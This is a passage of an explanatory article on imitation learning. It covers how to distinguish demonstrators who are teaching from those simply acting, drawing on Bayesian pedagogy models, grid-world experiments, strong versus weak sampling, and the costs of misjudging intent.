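# Telling Teaching from Ordinary Behavior in Imitation Data

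## Teaching and ordinary behavior as sources of imitation data

Imitation learning trains robots, language models and other systems to behave like the people in their data. The data are records of people doing things such as folding a towel, driving a car or writing a paragraph. Each record is called a demonstration, whether or not the person meant to demonstrate anything, and the sequence of situations and actions in it is called a trajectory. Some of these people were teaching, which means they chose their actions at least partly for what an observer would learn from them. Others were acting, which means they chose their actions only for their results in the world. Some papers call the two "showing" and "doing". A system that learns from both without telling them apart can copy the wrong things or misjudge what people wanted.

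A man tying his shoes before work finishes in a few seconds and hardly looks down. When he ties a shoe to teach his daughter, he slows down, makes the loops too big, stops where the laces cross and repeats that part. Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2020), in *Communication in Action*, use shoe-tying to introduce their theory of demonstration and list much the same changes. A motion sensor on the man's wrist would record each performance as a list of positions over time. Both performances end with a tied shoe, but the recording of the lesson would be longer and trace wider curves, with stretches where nothing moves and others that nearly duplicate earlier ones.

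If the man was only doing the task, he probably repeated the stretch because the lace slipped, and a robot should leave the repeat out. If he was teaching, the repeat marks a step that beginners get wrong. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) gives a similar example from cooking. Someone cooking a chicken for dinner works as efficiently as hygiene allows, but someone teaching a complete novice makes sure the novice sees them wash their hands thoroughly after handling the raw meat, so the novice learns that raw meat must not touch other food.

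### How systems learn from the records

The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025) defines imitation learning as acquiring a policy (a rule for choosing actions) by observing and imitating one or more proficient agents, collectively called "the expert". The definition does not specify why the expert was doing the task.

Behavior cloning is the simplest version. The system learns to predict the demonstrator's next action from the current situation and then takes that action. The demonstrator's purpose plays no part, so if half the people in the data pause before pulling the lace tight, the system will learn to pause about half the time. It will also learn actions that nobody intended. In TMTPost's *日薪120元，我给机器人当“老师”* (2026), a set of interviews with five people in the robot-data trade, a robot operator in Beijing says she sometimes closed the gripper on nothing without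 thinking, and the model trained on that data later twitched its gripper too.

Language models learn in the same way from text. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, spell out the correspondence. The situation is the prompt plus the text so far. The action is the next token, meaning a word or a piece of one, and taking the action appends that token to the text. Given documents numbered $i$, each with a context $x^i$ and tokens $a^i_1, \dots, a^i_H$, training looks for the model $\pi$ that maximizes

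$$\sum_{i}\sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi(a^i_h \mid x^i, a^i_{1:h-1}),$$

which is the behavior cloning objective with tokens in place of movements. A chemistry textbook, a forum quarrel and a shopping list are therefore all demonstrations. Rohatgi and colleagues also restate an earlier result: if the true source of the data is among the models under consideration, the learned distribution converges on the true one as the data grow. For text from the internet, the "true source" is a blend of people who were explaining something and people who were not, and a good copy of the source reproduces the blend.

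Inverse reinforcement learning infers the reward behind a person's actions, where a reward is a score for how good each outcome is to that person. It does this by comparing how probable the observed trajectory would be for someone pursuing each candidate reward. For example, a walker who detours around a patch of mud probably dislikes mud. The inference needs an assumption about how people turn rewards into actions, and in *Showing versus Doing*, Ho and colleagues point out that the usual assumption is that experts are only doing the task. A literal learner assumes this of every demonstrator, while a pragmatic learner assumes that every demonstrator was teaching. Suppose the walker goes around the mud, comes back, and goes around it again. A literal learner has to treat the second lap as a mistake or as a sign that the walker likes walking, but a pragmatic learner can take it as a deliberate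 signal to avoid mud.

### Intent, and what people confuse with it

Demonstrator intent is whether the person was teaching or acting. The words "at least partly" in the definition of teaching matter because people often have both motives at once. In *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues describe a father who wants his daughter's shoes to be tied and also wants her to learn to tie them. They call the first an instrumental goal and the second a belief-directed goal, and note that the two can compete. He counts as teaching even if he is also trying to get out of the house. A yes-or-no label for intent therefore simplifies something that comes in degrees.

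Intent is distinct from the goal of the task. In one experiment in *Showing versus Doing*, sixty people recruited online moved through a small grid with three possible goal squares. Some were told which square held the reward and earned a bonus for reaching it. Others were told to show a partner where the reward was, and their bonus depended on how well the partner then did. Both groups had the same goal squares, but the showing group more often took routes that ruled out the other squares. Robotics papers blur this distinction by using "intent" for the goal itself. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025) recovers "intent" from a few demonstrations as a compact program that explains why the person did what they did. In the shoe example, we could have the correct program and still not know whether the father was giving a lesson.

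Being good at a task is also different from being good at teaching it. Sun, Zhu and Howard (2026), in *Training Humans to Teach Robots*, studied the two skills separately. In simulation, they scripted sets of 30 successful demonstrations of grasping an object or inserting a peg. Some sets kept the path, contact angle and timing consistent, while others varied one of the three. Robots that learned from the varied sets succeeded 70 percentage points less often on average. The team then recruited 20 novices. Half practiced with augmented-reality cues for path, grasp and speed, and the other half practiced the same amount without cues. Both groups then recorded demonstrations of handling blocks without cues. Every recording completed the task, but robots that learned from the group that had practiced with cues did 63 points better on average. Two months later, on new tasks and with no refresher,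 a smaller advantage remained.

Both groups in that study were recording demonstrations for a robot, through the same headset with the same virtual gripper in view. The gap between them reflects how well they taught, and gives no reason to think that only one group meant to teach. The size of the gap is specific to one learning algorithm, with ten trials for each trained robot. But the simulation suggests that teaching is hard to recognize on sight, because its appearance depends on who the teacher thinks is learning and whether the teacher is right about how that learner learns. This robot learned best from demonstrations that were alike, whereas a father teaching a child exaggerates and repeats.

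Finally, a person can know they are being recorded without teaching. Shoba Kirubakaran packs aprons at a textile factory in Karur, in southern India. When a reporter met her for NPR's *These workers help train robots who could one day steal their jobs* (2026), she was wearing a GoPro for the third time, on the company's orders. She knew about the camera but was just doing her usual work, and nobody had told her that the footage would train robots. A person can also teach without having the recording in mind, as when a father teaches his daughter after forgetting about the security camera in the hallway.

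People who know they are being watched can change their behavior in ways that are easy to mistake for teaching. The gait study *All eyes on you* found that people walked faster and took longer strides in front of a large group of researchers, though they weren't teaching anyone to walk. Cameras seem to have less effect. Herath, Kulas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of video cameras on participant behaviour in research*, pooled earlier studies and estimated that 48% of participants noticed the camera and 15% reported changing their behavior because of it. The results of those studies varied widely, relied mostly on self-reports and had a high risk of bias. The 15% is therefore a rough figure, but it is enough to show that self-consciousness alone can cause people to depart from their everyday behavior.

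### People between the two poles

Much of the data people now collect for imitation comes from situations less clear-cut than either shoe example. It helps to ask who the person's intended audience was.

Kirubakaran had none. Salvador Arciga, a Los Angeles resident in PetaPixel's *People Are Wearing Cameras While Cleaning to Teach AI* (2026), earns $80 for two hours of footage. He presumably knows that a company will use it, so his audience is a buyer, but the chores are largely ordinary ones. As he puts it, "I need to do chores anyway". A woman in Chongqing who spoke to TMTPost also films housework at home with a camera on her head, but one of her tasks is to spread a bedsheet fifty times, at about three minutes a clip, which no household needs. Colleagues check the size of her movements, the picture and the lighting, and part of her pay depends on how many usable hours she delivers. Whoever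 wrote the checking rules had a learner in mind, but she may only want her clips accepted. If so, she is acting, by the definition above, even though this is hardly ordinary housekeeping.

Paid robot operators are the hardest case because the same job is compatible with several states of mind. They often work by teleoperation, controlling a robot by hand from a distance to record training data. An operator may be teaching the machine. One operator in Beijing, who tells her family to think of her as a kindergarten teacher, has learned to adjust to the angles the robot can reach and tells her superiors when the prescribed steps are awkward. An operator may instead be teaching an imagined person. *Improving Human-Robot Teaching by Quantifying and Reducing Mental Model Mismatch* (2025) notes that the complexity of robots makes it hard for people to form an accurate picture of how they work, and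 it is easy to imagine a human pupil instead. At Objectways, a company in Karur whose staff record themselves opening bottles with robot claws about a hundred times, one employee told NPR that "The robot is like a child". Someone who believes that may well slow down and exaggerate their movements, which could suit a child better than the robot.

An operator may also just be finishing the episode, with no thought of teaching. The Miami Herald's *Silicon Valley's humanoid robots are learning how to do your job* profiles Fernando Flores, who steers robot arms through pouring the same cup of coffee hundreds of times. "It becomes second nature after a while," he says. People who record robot data with wearable equipment describe something similar. A 22-year-old in Shanxi told TMTPost that he had to produce at least three valid hours a day and that the work was not much different from tightening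 screws in a factory. He also had to vary how he folded each garment because the company wanted variety, so the variety in his recordings is little evidence of what he thought a robot needed to see. Another collector, in Guangzhou, worked for months without seeing a robot. Journalists chose these few people to interview, so their accounts show that the different attitudes exist but not how common each one is in any dataset.

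Someone livestreaming a video game might play to win for a while, explain a trick to newcomers, and then take a ridiculous risk to entertain viewers. The explanation is teaching and the ordinary play is acting. The stunt also counts as acting because it is meant to entertain viewers, not inform them, though it is a bad guide to winning. Communication is a broader category than teaching, and its signs also vary. In *Signers and Speakers Show Distinct Temporal Kinematic Signatures*, Liu, Pouw and colleagues (2025) found that communicating made speakers' hand movements jerkier and signers' smoother.

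A programmer writes code for a computer to run and comments for colleagues to understand. Those colleagues already know the project, so a good comment explains the odd line and omits what the team takes for granted. A language model trained on the file therefore learns from explanations meant for people with far more context than it has. A textbook, written for students at a known level, is about as close to pure teaching as text comes. Its author chooses examples because they are instructive, which also makes them unrepresentative. For example, most exercises in an algebra book have whole-number answers, so a reader who treated them as a sample of real measurements would wrongly expect most measurements to be whole numbers.

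### What to put the label on

Several of these people were teaching at one moment and acting at the next, so it matters whether a label of intent covers a whole record, a segment of it or a single action. The father may tie the left shoe slowly for his daughter and the right one fast because they are late. A program file alternates between code and comments. The Beijing operator's empty pinch was a single unplanned action in an episode she otherwise meant as teaching.

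Labeling a whole record takes little work and is often the only option, because the collector's knowledge of who made the recording, for whom, and under what instructions (its provenance) usually applies to all of it. But the label then covers every action in the record. A robot that records 30 actions a second, the control rate in the study by Sun and colleagues, produces 3,600 in two minutes, and a pragmatic learner told that the episode was teaching will look for a message in each one, including the pinch. Labeling single actions avoids this but requires 3,600 judgments, most of them based on almost no evidence, since one thirtieth of a second of a moving hand looks much the same whether or not the person is teaching. Labeling segments is a compromise. A longer segment offers more evidence about the person's intent but is also more likely to include a change of intent, and somebody has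 to decide where the boundaries fall. The choice of unit determines what a detector classifies, the consequences of an error, and what a training method can later weight or leave out.

The remaining work starts with a model of how teaching changes behavior, because a recording can't be evidence of teaching or of ordinary behavior without a prediction of what each looks like. The next step is to weigh the errors, since mistaking teaching for ordinary behavior does different damage from the reverse. The third is to check whether the data can distinguish the two at all, before anyone pays for labels. The records can then be labeled and used for training.

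## A model of how teaching changes behavior, and the test it gives

In *Showing versus Doing* (NeurIPS 2016; one online copy is dated October 2026), Ho and colleagues worked out how probable a trajectory would be if the person were teaching and if they were only acting. They start with a person who is acting, add an observer who tries to infer what that person wants, and then ask how the person would behave if they wanted the observer to infer correctly.

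### The actor, the observer and the teacher

The actor tries to get as much reward as possible and mostly succeeds. Let $Q^*_R(s,a)$ stand for the total reward the actor can expect after taking action $a$ in situation $s$ and doing as well as possible from then on, when the reward function is $R$. The actor's choices then follow a rule known as softmax:

$$P_{\text{act}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{\exp\{Q^*_R(s,a)/\lambda\}}{\sum_{a'} \exp\{Q^*_R(s,a')/\lambda\}}$$

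Better actions are more probable, and $\lambda$ controls how much more. Suppose one action is worth 10 points and the only alternative is worth 8. With $\lambda = 0.5$ the actor picks the better one 98% of the time, and with $\lambda = 2$, 73% of the time. As $\lambda$ grows further, this probability approaches 50%. Allowing for mistakes is realistic, and it keeps a single mistake from ruling out every possible reward.

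In the simplest worlds, where an action always has the same result, the probability of a whole trajectory $j$ is the product of the probabilities of its actions:

$$P_{\text{act}}(j \mid R) = \prod_t P_{\text{act}}(a_t \mid s_t, R)$$

The observer sees the trajectory, doesn't know the reward, and assumes that the person is acting. This is the literal learner. By Bayes' rule, the observer's belief in $R$ after seeing $j$ is

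$$P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{act}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{act}}(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

where $P(R)$ is how probable the observer thought $R$ was beforehand. Ho and colleagues make all the candidate rewards equally probable at the start.

The teacher knows the true reward and chooses among whole trajectories according to what the observer would conclude from each:

$$P_{\text{teach}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

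The exponent $\alpha$ sets how strongly the teacher favors convincing trajectories. At $\alpha = 0$ every trajectory is equally likely, at $\alpha = 1$ the teacher picks trajectories in proportion to the belief they produce, and as $\alpha$ grows the teacher increasingly picks the most convincing one. The sum in the denominator is over a finite set, because Ho and colleagues keep only trajectories up to a maximum length that an actor would produce with at least a small minimum probability under one of the rewards.

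A small example shows where teaching and acting differ. Someone starts between two goals, X and Y, and can reach X by two equally short routes. The clear route leads away from Y at once, while the ambiguous route begins with a step that would also suit a person going to Y. Suppose an actor who wants X takes each route 47% of the time and ends up at Y by mistake the other 6%. An actor who wants Y reaches X by mistake, 5% of the time by the ambiguous route and 1% by the clear one. An observer who sees the clear route gives a probability of 0.47/0.48, or 98%, that the goal is X. After the ambiguous route, the probability is 0.47/0.52, or 90%. The actor is indifferent between the two routes, but the teacher prefers the clear one because it leaves the observer more certain of the goal. Ho and colleagues prove that the teacher has this preference in a grid like this for any actor who follows softmax.

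How much the teacher prefers the clear route depends heavily on $\alpha$. With the numbers above and $\alpha = 1$, the teacher takes the clear route 49% of the time and the ambiguous one 45% of the time, which would be very hard to tell from acting. With $\alpha = 20$, the split is 83% to 17%. When Ho and colleagues later fitted the model to people who were teaching, the best values of $\alpha$ ranged from 1 to 20, depending on which reward they had to convey.

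The model also predicts loops. If extra steps cost nothing, a teacher can go back to an informative step and take it again, as the walker did who circled the mud twice. But the formula for the teacher contains no direct penalty for a wasteful trajectory, so it handles real costs poorly. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, repaired this by giving the teacher a reward of their own at each step:

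$$R_{\text{teach}} = R + \kappa\,\bigl(b_{t+1} - b_t\bigr)$$

Here $R$ is the ordinary reward for the step, $b_t$ is the observer's belief in the true task before the step, and $b_{t+1}$ is that belief afterwards. The weight $\kappa$ is how many points the teacher would give up to make the observer surer of the true task. Someone with $\kappa = 0$ is acting without teaching. The father who ties his daughter's shoe has a small $\kappa$ when he is running late and a larger one on a free afternoon.

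### Running the model backwards

The formulas go from intent and reward to behavior. A detector has the behavior and wants the intent, usually without knowing the reward either, so it has to infer both together. Write $I$ for intent, which is either teaching or acting. Bayes' rule gives a joint posterior, a probability for every combination of intent and reward:

$$P(I, R \mid j) = \frac{P(j \mid I, R)\,P(I)\,P(R)}{\sum_{I', R'} P(j \mid I', R')\,P(I')\,P(R')}$$

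We substitute $P_{\text{teach}}$ or $P_{\text{act}}$ for $P(j \mid I, R)$. Summing the posterior over rewards gives the probability that the person was teaching. Summing it over intents gives a belief about the reward that accounts for uncertainty about the intent.

Suppose someone crosses a park to reach a gate. A lawn and a paved path offer equally short ways across, and we don't know whether the rules permit walking on the grass. If they do, an actor has no preference and takes the grass half the time. If they forbid it, the actor keeps to the pavement. A literal observer who sees a walk on the grass is therefore certain that grass is allowed, while one who sees a walk on the pavement gives that only a 1/3 chance. So a teacher who wants to convey that grass is allowed favors the grass by $3^{\alpha}$ to 1. That is 75% of the time at $\alpha = 1$ and more than 99% at $\alpha = 5$. To keep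 the arithmetic simple, let the teacher always take it. The probabilities are then:

| Intent and rule | Walk on grass | Walk on pavement |
|---|---|---|
| Acting, grass allowed | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Teaching, grass allowed | 1 | 0 |
| Acting, grass forbidden | 0 | 1 |
| Teaching, grass forbidden | 0 | 1 |

We assume all four rows have the same prior probability. After a walk on the grass, only the top two rows remain possible, with weights of 1/2 and 1. The chance that the walker was teaching is 1/(1 + 1/2), or 2/3, and we know that grass is allowed. After a walk on the pavement, the weights are 1/2, 0, 1 and 1, which total 2.5. The chance that the walker was teaching is 1/2.5, or 0.4, and the chance that grass is forbidden is 2/2.5, or 0.8.

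Walking on the pavement is ordinary behavior, but we still learn a little about intent from it. A teacher in a park that allowed walking on the grass would have walked on it, so a walk on the pavement counts slightly against teaching. The learner's belief about the rule lies between those of the two simpler learners. A literal learner would give a ban a probability of 2/3, a pragmatic learner would be certain of it, and weighting those answers by 0.6 and 0.4 gives 0.8.

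The same calculation gives the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the walk is under teaching than under acting, averaged over the possible rules. It is 2 for the grass and 2/3 for the pavement. It helps to keep this ratio separate from the prior, because even odds of teaching are generous for most data. If only one walker in a hundred were teaching, a walk on the grass would raise the chance of teaching from 1% to just 2%. The ratio also depends on what else we know. If we already know that grass is allowed, a walk on the pavement shows that the walker was acting. If we know that grass is forbidden, the ratio is 1 and we learn nothing about intent from the walk.

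The chance of teaching also depends on how reliably the teacher is assumed to choose the best demonstration. If a teacher who always does so is replaced by one with $\alpha = 1$, the chance of teaching is 0.6 after a walk on the grass and about 0.45 after a walk on the pavement. Both numbers are closer to one half than before because a less reliable teacher behaves more like an actor. A detector built on this model therefore needs an estimate, based on experiments, of how people teach.

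### What people did on the grids

The first experiment in *Showing versus Doing* directly measured the preference for clear routes, using three possible goal squares. Ho and colleagues excluded one of the 60 recruits. For two of the goals, they counted how many of three rounds each person finished by the path that made the goal clear. People showing a partner the goal took that path in 1.82 rounds on average, compared with 1.05 for people only collecting the reward.

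Those averages give a rough likelihood ratio. The teaching group took the clear path about 61% of the time and the acting group 35%, so one clear path is 1.7 times more probable under teaching. If the odds start even, seeing one clear path raises the probability of teaching to 63%. The difference between the groups is well beyond chance, but a single path is weak evidence because actors also take the clear one about a third of the time. The model predicted no difference for the third goal, in the corner of the grid, but the teaching group zigzagged toward it more often (0.83 rounds against 0.26), perhaps to look as if they were heading straight for it. A detector that relied on the model alone would have missed this difference.

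The second experiment gave people something harder to convey. Another 60 recruits, 58 after exclusions, moved through a grid with orange, purple and blue tiles on the way to a goal. Each color was either safe or took away two points, which makes eight possible reward functions, and the participants knew which one applied in each round. Half played only for points. The others also knew that a partner would watch their path, without seeing the points, and then use what they had learned on a different grid. Ho and colleagues explain in *Communication in Action* that the different grid is essential, because if the partner only had to cross the same grid, the best way to teach would be to cross it efficiently and let the partner copy.

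People who were playing took short routes, while people who were teaching took detours to step on several safe colors and stayed on colored tiles when plain ones were available. The teachers also went back and forth across the boundary between two safe colors. On average, they returned to a tile they had already visited 1.38 times, compared with 0.10 times for the players. Both groups earned about the same number of points, because extra steps on safe tiles didn't lose them points.

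Ho and colleagues then passed the paths to a standard inverse reinforcement learning algorithm. The algorithm is a literal learner and was not told that only eight reward functions were possible, but it still recovered the true rewards more accurately from the teaching paths than from the ordinary ones. This fits the model's definition of a teacher as someone who plans for a literal observer.

Some of the conference's reviewers were not convinced by the version that Ho and colleagues submitted. One thought the comparison with human behavior was too qualitative and noted that the figures showed only the model's two most probable paths. Another pointed out that roundabout routes over safe tiles were not suboptimal if steps carried no penalty. A third asked whether people who teach might simply behave more randomly, in which case almost any noisier model would fit them better. Ho and colleagues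 answered this last objection in the published paper by allowing the acting model any degree of randomness. The teaching model still fitted the teaching group better, while the acting model fitted the other groups better.

In their 2018 paper, Ho and colleagues formally tested the objection on the same data. Acting is a special case of the newer model in which actions convey nothing to an observer, so they could test whether adding the teaching component improved the fit by more than chance. It did for seven of the eight reward functions in the teaching group and one of the eight in the acting group. One false positive in eight tests at the 5% level is not surprising.

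In Experiment 1a of *Communication in Action*, Ho and colleagues analyzed individuals, with 29 people in each condition. They fitted both models to each person's eight rounds and computed a likelihood-ratio statistic, which is larger the more the teaching model improves on the acting model. The statistic averaged 13.50 for people teaching and 3.47 for people acting. When they shuffled the group labels 10,000 times, no shuffle produced a difference as large.

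This statistic is twice the logarithm of a ratio comparing the best-fitting version of each model, and it is easy to confuse with the likelihood ratio defined above. Since the teaching model contains the acting model and has three more adjustable parameters, it can never fit worse, and a pure actor should score about 3 on average by chance. The acting group's 3.47 is close to that. But a score of 3.47 also means that the person's paths were nearly six times more probable under the best-fitting teaching model than under the best-fitting acting model, so using the raw ratio as a detector would label many ordinary players as teachers.

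The individual scores also overlap. The standard deviations were 8.78 for teaching and 4.63 for acting, so a teacher one standard deviation below average would score 4.72 and an actor one standard deviation above average would score 8.10. With eight rounds from a known person and the true reward given, the scores separated the groups clearly but could not classify everyone correctly.

The same paper contains something very close to the joint posterior. Ho and colleagues simulated an observer who was unsure both which colors were safe and whether the demonstrator meant to be informative, and showed it the human paths. Its belief that the demonstrator meant to be informative was reliably higher for people who were teaching, but the estimated effect was only 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. So an uncertain observer can find some evidence of intent to teach, but one short path provides only a little.

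These three papers overlap too much to count as three confirmations. The 2018 paper reanalyzes the 2016 data, and Experiment 1a in *Communication in Action* has the same design, the same 60 recruits and the same two exclusions. The independent evidence comes from Experiment 2a in *Communication in Action*, in which 80 new people moved through grids and lost a point for every step. Green "jumper" tiles could carry a player over the next tile, and players lost ten points on red tiles. In some rounds the jumpers were strong and worked three times in four, and in others they were weak and worked one time in four. Players in the teaching condition had to convey to a partner whether the jumpers were strong or weak.

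These players jumped more often than those who were only trying to reach the goal, even though the extra jumps lost them points. They also took more risks. The odds that a given jump could land on a red tile were about 2.7 times as high in the teaching group. Only an observer who thinks about what the player wants can learn from the risk itself. Such an observer can infer that someone willing to jump toward a red tile must expect the jump to work, and so is probably strong, even if the jump fails. Ho and colleagues also simulated a second teacher, who assumed that observers learn only from whether jumps succeed. This teacher jumped more often than an actor but did not take extra risks. People behaved more like the teacher who plans for an observer with a theory of other minds.

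The test separated the groups more sharply here. The statistic averaged about 32 in the teaching group and 4.5 in the acting group, and the unsure observer's belief moved by 0.17. But this time the teaching model also fitted the acting group better than chance would explain. Ordinary players evidently did some things that the teaching model could account for and the acting model could not. A detector that has only two categories will put all behavior into one of them, including behavior that belongs in neither.

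### Why a detour is not enough

Teachers in these experiments took longer paths and repeated themselves. A program can measure path length without a model of an observer, but inefficiency alone doesn't identify teaching. In the model, a trajectory is probable under teaching only if it raises an observer's belief in the true reward. A lost tourist who wanders across the lawn and back also takes a long path, but an observer learns little from it.

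People use something like inefficiency to judge whether a movement is communicative. In *People infer communicative action through an expectation for efficient communication*, Royka, Chen and colleagues (2022) predicted that people would see a movement as communicative when it was unlikely to serve any goal in the outside world, especially when it was repetitive. Their experiments supported this both in communities integrated into market economies and in communities that were not.

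In *Communicating through Acting* (2025), Gong, Jiang and colleagues found that useless movements don't always look communicative. They filmed an actress making 30 everyday movements, such as twisting a puzzle cube, in three settings: with the object in her hand, with the object untouched within her reach, and with an empty table. The movement itself stayed the same. Thirty students rated how communicative each one-second clip was on a scale from 1 to 7. Clips averaged 5.29 when the object lay within reach, 4.23 when she held it, and 3.87 when the table was empty. The students' written descriptions suggest why the empty table scored lowest. They identified the intended action only 42% of the time in those clips, against 85% when the object lay nearby. A movement looked most communicative when viewers could tell its purpose and see that it wasn't achieving it.

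Students at one university rated communication in general, from very short clips. Still, the pattern agrees with the model. The teacher's detour is informative because the observer already knows roughly what an efficient person would do with each possible goal. A detector that measures wasted motion therefore also needs some account of the task.

### Teaching with sets of examples

Much imitation data, text above all, consists of examples and not of movements through space. The same reasoning applies to them, and psychologists worked it out for examples first. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014), in *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, describe a teacher who has a concept $h$ in mind and picks data $d$ to convey it:

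$$P_{\text{teach}}(d \mid h) \propto P_{\text{learn}}(h \mid d)^{\alpha}$$

This is the same teacher as before, except that a concept replaces the reward and a set of examples replaces the trajectory. Ho and colleagues illustrate it with the concept "even numbers". Someone drawing three even numbers at random, with repeats allowed, is as likely to draw {2, 2, 2} as {2, 18, 202}. But a learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will probably conclude that the concept is "the number 2", so a teacher chooses {2, 18, 202}.

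Suppose the learner considers only two concepts, "the number 2" and "even numbers up to 1,000", and the second is correct. There are 500 such even numbers, so the chance of randomly drawing 2 three times in a row is one in 125 million under the correct concept, but it is certain under "the number 2". A learner who sees {2, 2, 2} will therefore almost rule out the correct concept, while one who sees {2, 18, 202} will identify it. But {2, 18, 202} is weak evidence of teaching, because nearly every random draw of three contains a number other than 2 and would identify the concept equally well. The set starts to look chosen only if the learner might also believe the concept is "even numbers below 20" or "numbers that end in 2". What counts as a sign of teaching therefore depends on which misunderstandings the teacher is trying to prevent.

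Shafto and colleagues go one step further than *Showing versus Doing*. Their learner knows that the examples come from a teacher, the teacher knows that the learner knows, and the calculation repeats until neither side's choices change. A "line game" in their appendix illustrates the first round. The teacher has one of six line segments in mind, and the learner has to identify it from two points, each labeled as inside or outside the segment. Three pairs of points fit the target segment. Two of them each fit one other segment as well, so either one gives the learner a 50% belief in the right answer. The third pair, which marks both ends, fits only the target and gives 100%. A random process picks each pair with probability one third. The teacher, with $\alpha = 1$, picks the ends with probability 1/(0.5 + 1 + 0.5), or one half. Seeing the ends is therefore 1.5 times as probable under teaching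 as under random choice.

People do this more strongly than the toy case suggests. In a version with rectangles, 18 students chose two points to help a learner guess a rectangle on a board. After correcting for area, 87% of the points they placed inside the rectangle were in its corners. Of the points they placed outside it, 97% were in the band nearest the edge. Random selection would have spread both kinds evenly. The corners make up four ninths of the rectangle, so a teacher is roughly 1.9 times as likely as a random process to choose a point there. Two such points would be fairly good evidence of teaching if they were independent.

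In practice, teaching examples often aren't independent. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) asked people to teach regular expressions, which are patterns that match certain strings of text, by giving examples of matching and non-matching strings. The helpful examples came in clusters, so one example depended on another and the order carried information. A detector that multiplied the likelihood ratios of single examples would count the same evidence several times, but one that looked at the whole sequence could treat the clusters as a sign of teaching.

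### Strong and weak sampling

Examples can also arise without a teacher, through weak or strong sampling, and the two support different conclusions from the same data. In weak sampling, someone picks an object without regard to the concept and then labels it, like a speaker who points around the room with closed eyes and says "cat" or "not a cat". The probability of a positive example $x$ is the same under every concept that contains it, so the example only eliminates concepts that don't. In strong sampling, the example comes at random from the members of the concept, so a concept $h$ with $|h|$ members gives each of them a probability of $1/|h|$.

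That small difference produces what psychologists call the size principle. Under strong sampling, $n$ independent examples that fit two concepts favor the smaller one by a factor of

$$\left(\frac{|h_{\text{large}}|}{|h_{\text{small}}|}\right)^{n}$$

For example, the numbers 10, 30 and 60 fit both "even numbers up to 100", which has 50 members, and "multiples of ten up to 100", which has 10. As a strong sample, they favor the multiples of ten by $5^3$, or 125 to 1, because a random draw of even numbers would probably have included something like 34. They favor neither concept if they are a weak sample. A teacher differs from both kinds of sampling by also considering which rival concepts each example would rule out. When the concept is a rectangle, points sampled inside it can fall anywhere under either kind of sampling, and only a teacher has a reason to pick the corners.

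Real data seldom match either type of sampling exactly. Navarro, Dry and Lee (2012), in *Sampling assumptions in inductive generalization*, give the example of someone working out how strong beer is. The first two beers are the same Australian brand, and the next two are Australian as well, all at about 4.5% alcohol. If these were four independent draws from all the world's beers, the drinker could conclude that beer is always around that strength. But the second bottle adds nothing to the first, and a Belgian beer at 8.5% should come as no great shock. Navarro and colleagues therefore treat each example as strongly sampled with probability $\theta$ and weakly sampled otherwise. For a concept that contains $x$,

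$$P(x \mid h, \theta) = (1-\theta)\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|} + \theta\frac{1}{|h|}$$

where $|\mathcal{X}|$ is the number of possible objects. At $\theta = 0$ the formula gives weak sampling and at $\theta = 1$ strong sampling.

They then estimated $\theta$ for individual people. In the first experiment, 22 students saw a few temperatures at which a bacterium could survive and judged whether it could survive at 24 others. They then saw more temperatures and judged again, and did the same for two other topics, making 216 judgments each. When new examples fall inside the old range, a person who assumes weak sampling has no reason to change their mind, but a person who assumes strong sampling should become more doubtful about temperatures outside it, because if the bacterium could survive across a wider range, a more distant example would probably have appeared by now.

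On average, people adjusted only slightly. Their judgments for values outside the range fell by 2.3 percentage points each time the sample grew, and by 3.0 points in a second experiment with 20 people. But individuals differed widely. Some didn't adjust at all, some adjusted as much as pure strong sampling would require, and most were in between, with modest values of $\theta$. The mixture described individuals well, with a median correlation between predicted and actual judgments of 0.77 in the first experiment and 0.90 in the second. Estimating $\theta$ required several sample sizes for each person, because from a single set of judgments, someone who assumes strong sampling is hard to tell from someone who expected a narrow range from the start.

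The second experiment also varied the story behind the examples. Some participants read that a local guide had handed them delicious fruit, and others that they had gathered the fruit roughly at random. The story had no detectable effect on $\theta$, and Navarro and colleagues suspect that the hint was too subtle. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, Fernbach (2006) had found that people followed the size principle more often when he made strong sampling explicit, though still not consistently. People's habits are therefore a poor guide to how an imitation learner should treat information about how its examples were chosen, because that information can matter a great deal mathematically even when people ignore it.

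In these experiments $\theta$ describes what a learner assumes about the data, and the same construction can describe the data themselves. If a share $w$ of the people in a dataset were teaching, a trajectory drawn from it has probability

$$P(j \mid R) = (1-w)\,P_{\text{act}}(j \mid R) + w\,P_{\text{teach}}(j \mid R)$$

With $w = 1/2$, this is the calculation from the park example. A computer can work out every term on a grid with eight possible rewards, but for a video of someone folding a towel, nobody has a complete list of what the person might have wanted to convey or of the other ways they could have moved their hands. The evidence that teaching follows this model comes from tasks small enough that both can be listed.

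## What a wrong guess about intent costs

Suppose someone cleans a blender without unplugging it. A pragmatic learner who thinks the person is teaching concludes that unplugging is unnecessary, because a teacher would have pulled the plug if it mattered. If the person was only cleaning the blender, that conclusion is much too strong, since they may have skipped the step because they were in a hurry. Now suppose the person was teaching, but the learner thinks they were only cleaning the blender. The learner allows for the chance that they were careless, and keeps unplugging blenders that don't need it. This conclusion is too weak, though it is in the right direction.

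In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) illustrate both errors with the walk across the park on grass or pavement, then ask which is worse.

### The proof, and what it leaves open

Their answer covers every common-payoff game, meaning any game in which both players receive the same score. Teaching a robot is such a game if the person and the robot share the goal of having the robot learn the right reward. The score can be the accuracy of the robot's guess or the reward it later earns.

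Let $S_{TP}$ be the score when a pragmatic learner watches a teacher, and $S_{TL}$ the score when a literal learner does. Let $S_{AP}$ and $S_{AL}$ be the matching scores when the person is acting. Then

$$S_{TP} \ge S_{TL} \ge S_{AL} \ge S_{AP}$$

Each inequality takes one step to prove:

1. The pragmatic learner is the best possible response to a teacher, so with a teacher it does at least as well as the literal learner.
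2. The teacher chose their behavior to improve on acting in front of a literal learner, so a literal learner does at least as well with a teacher as with an actor.
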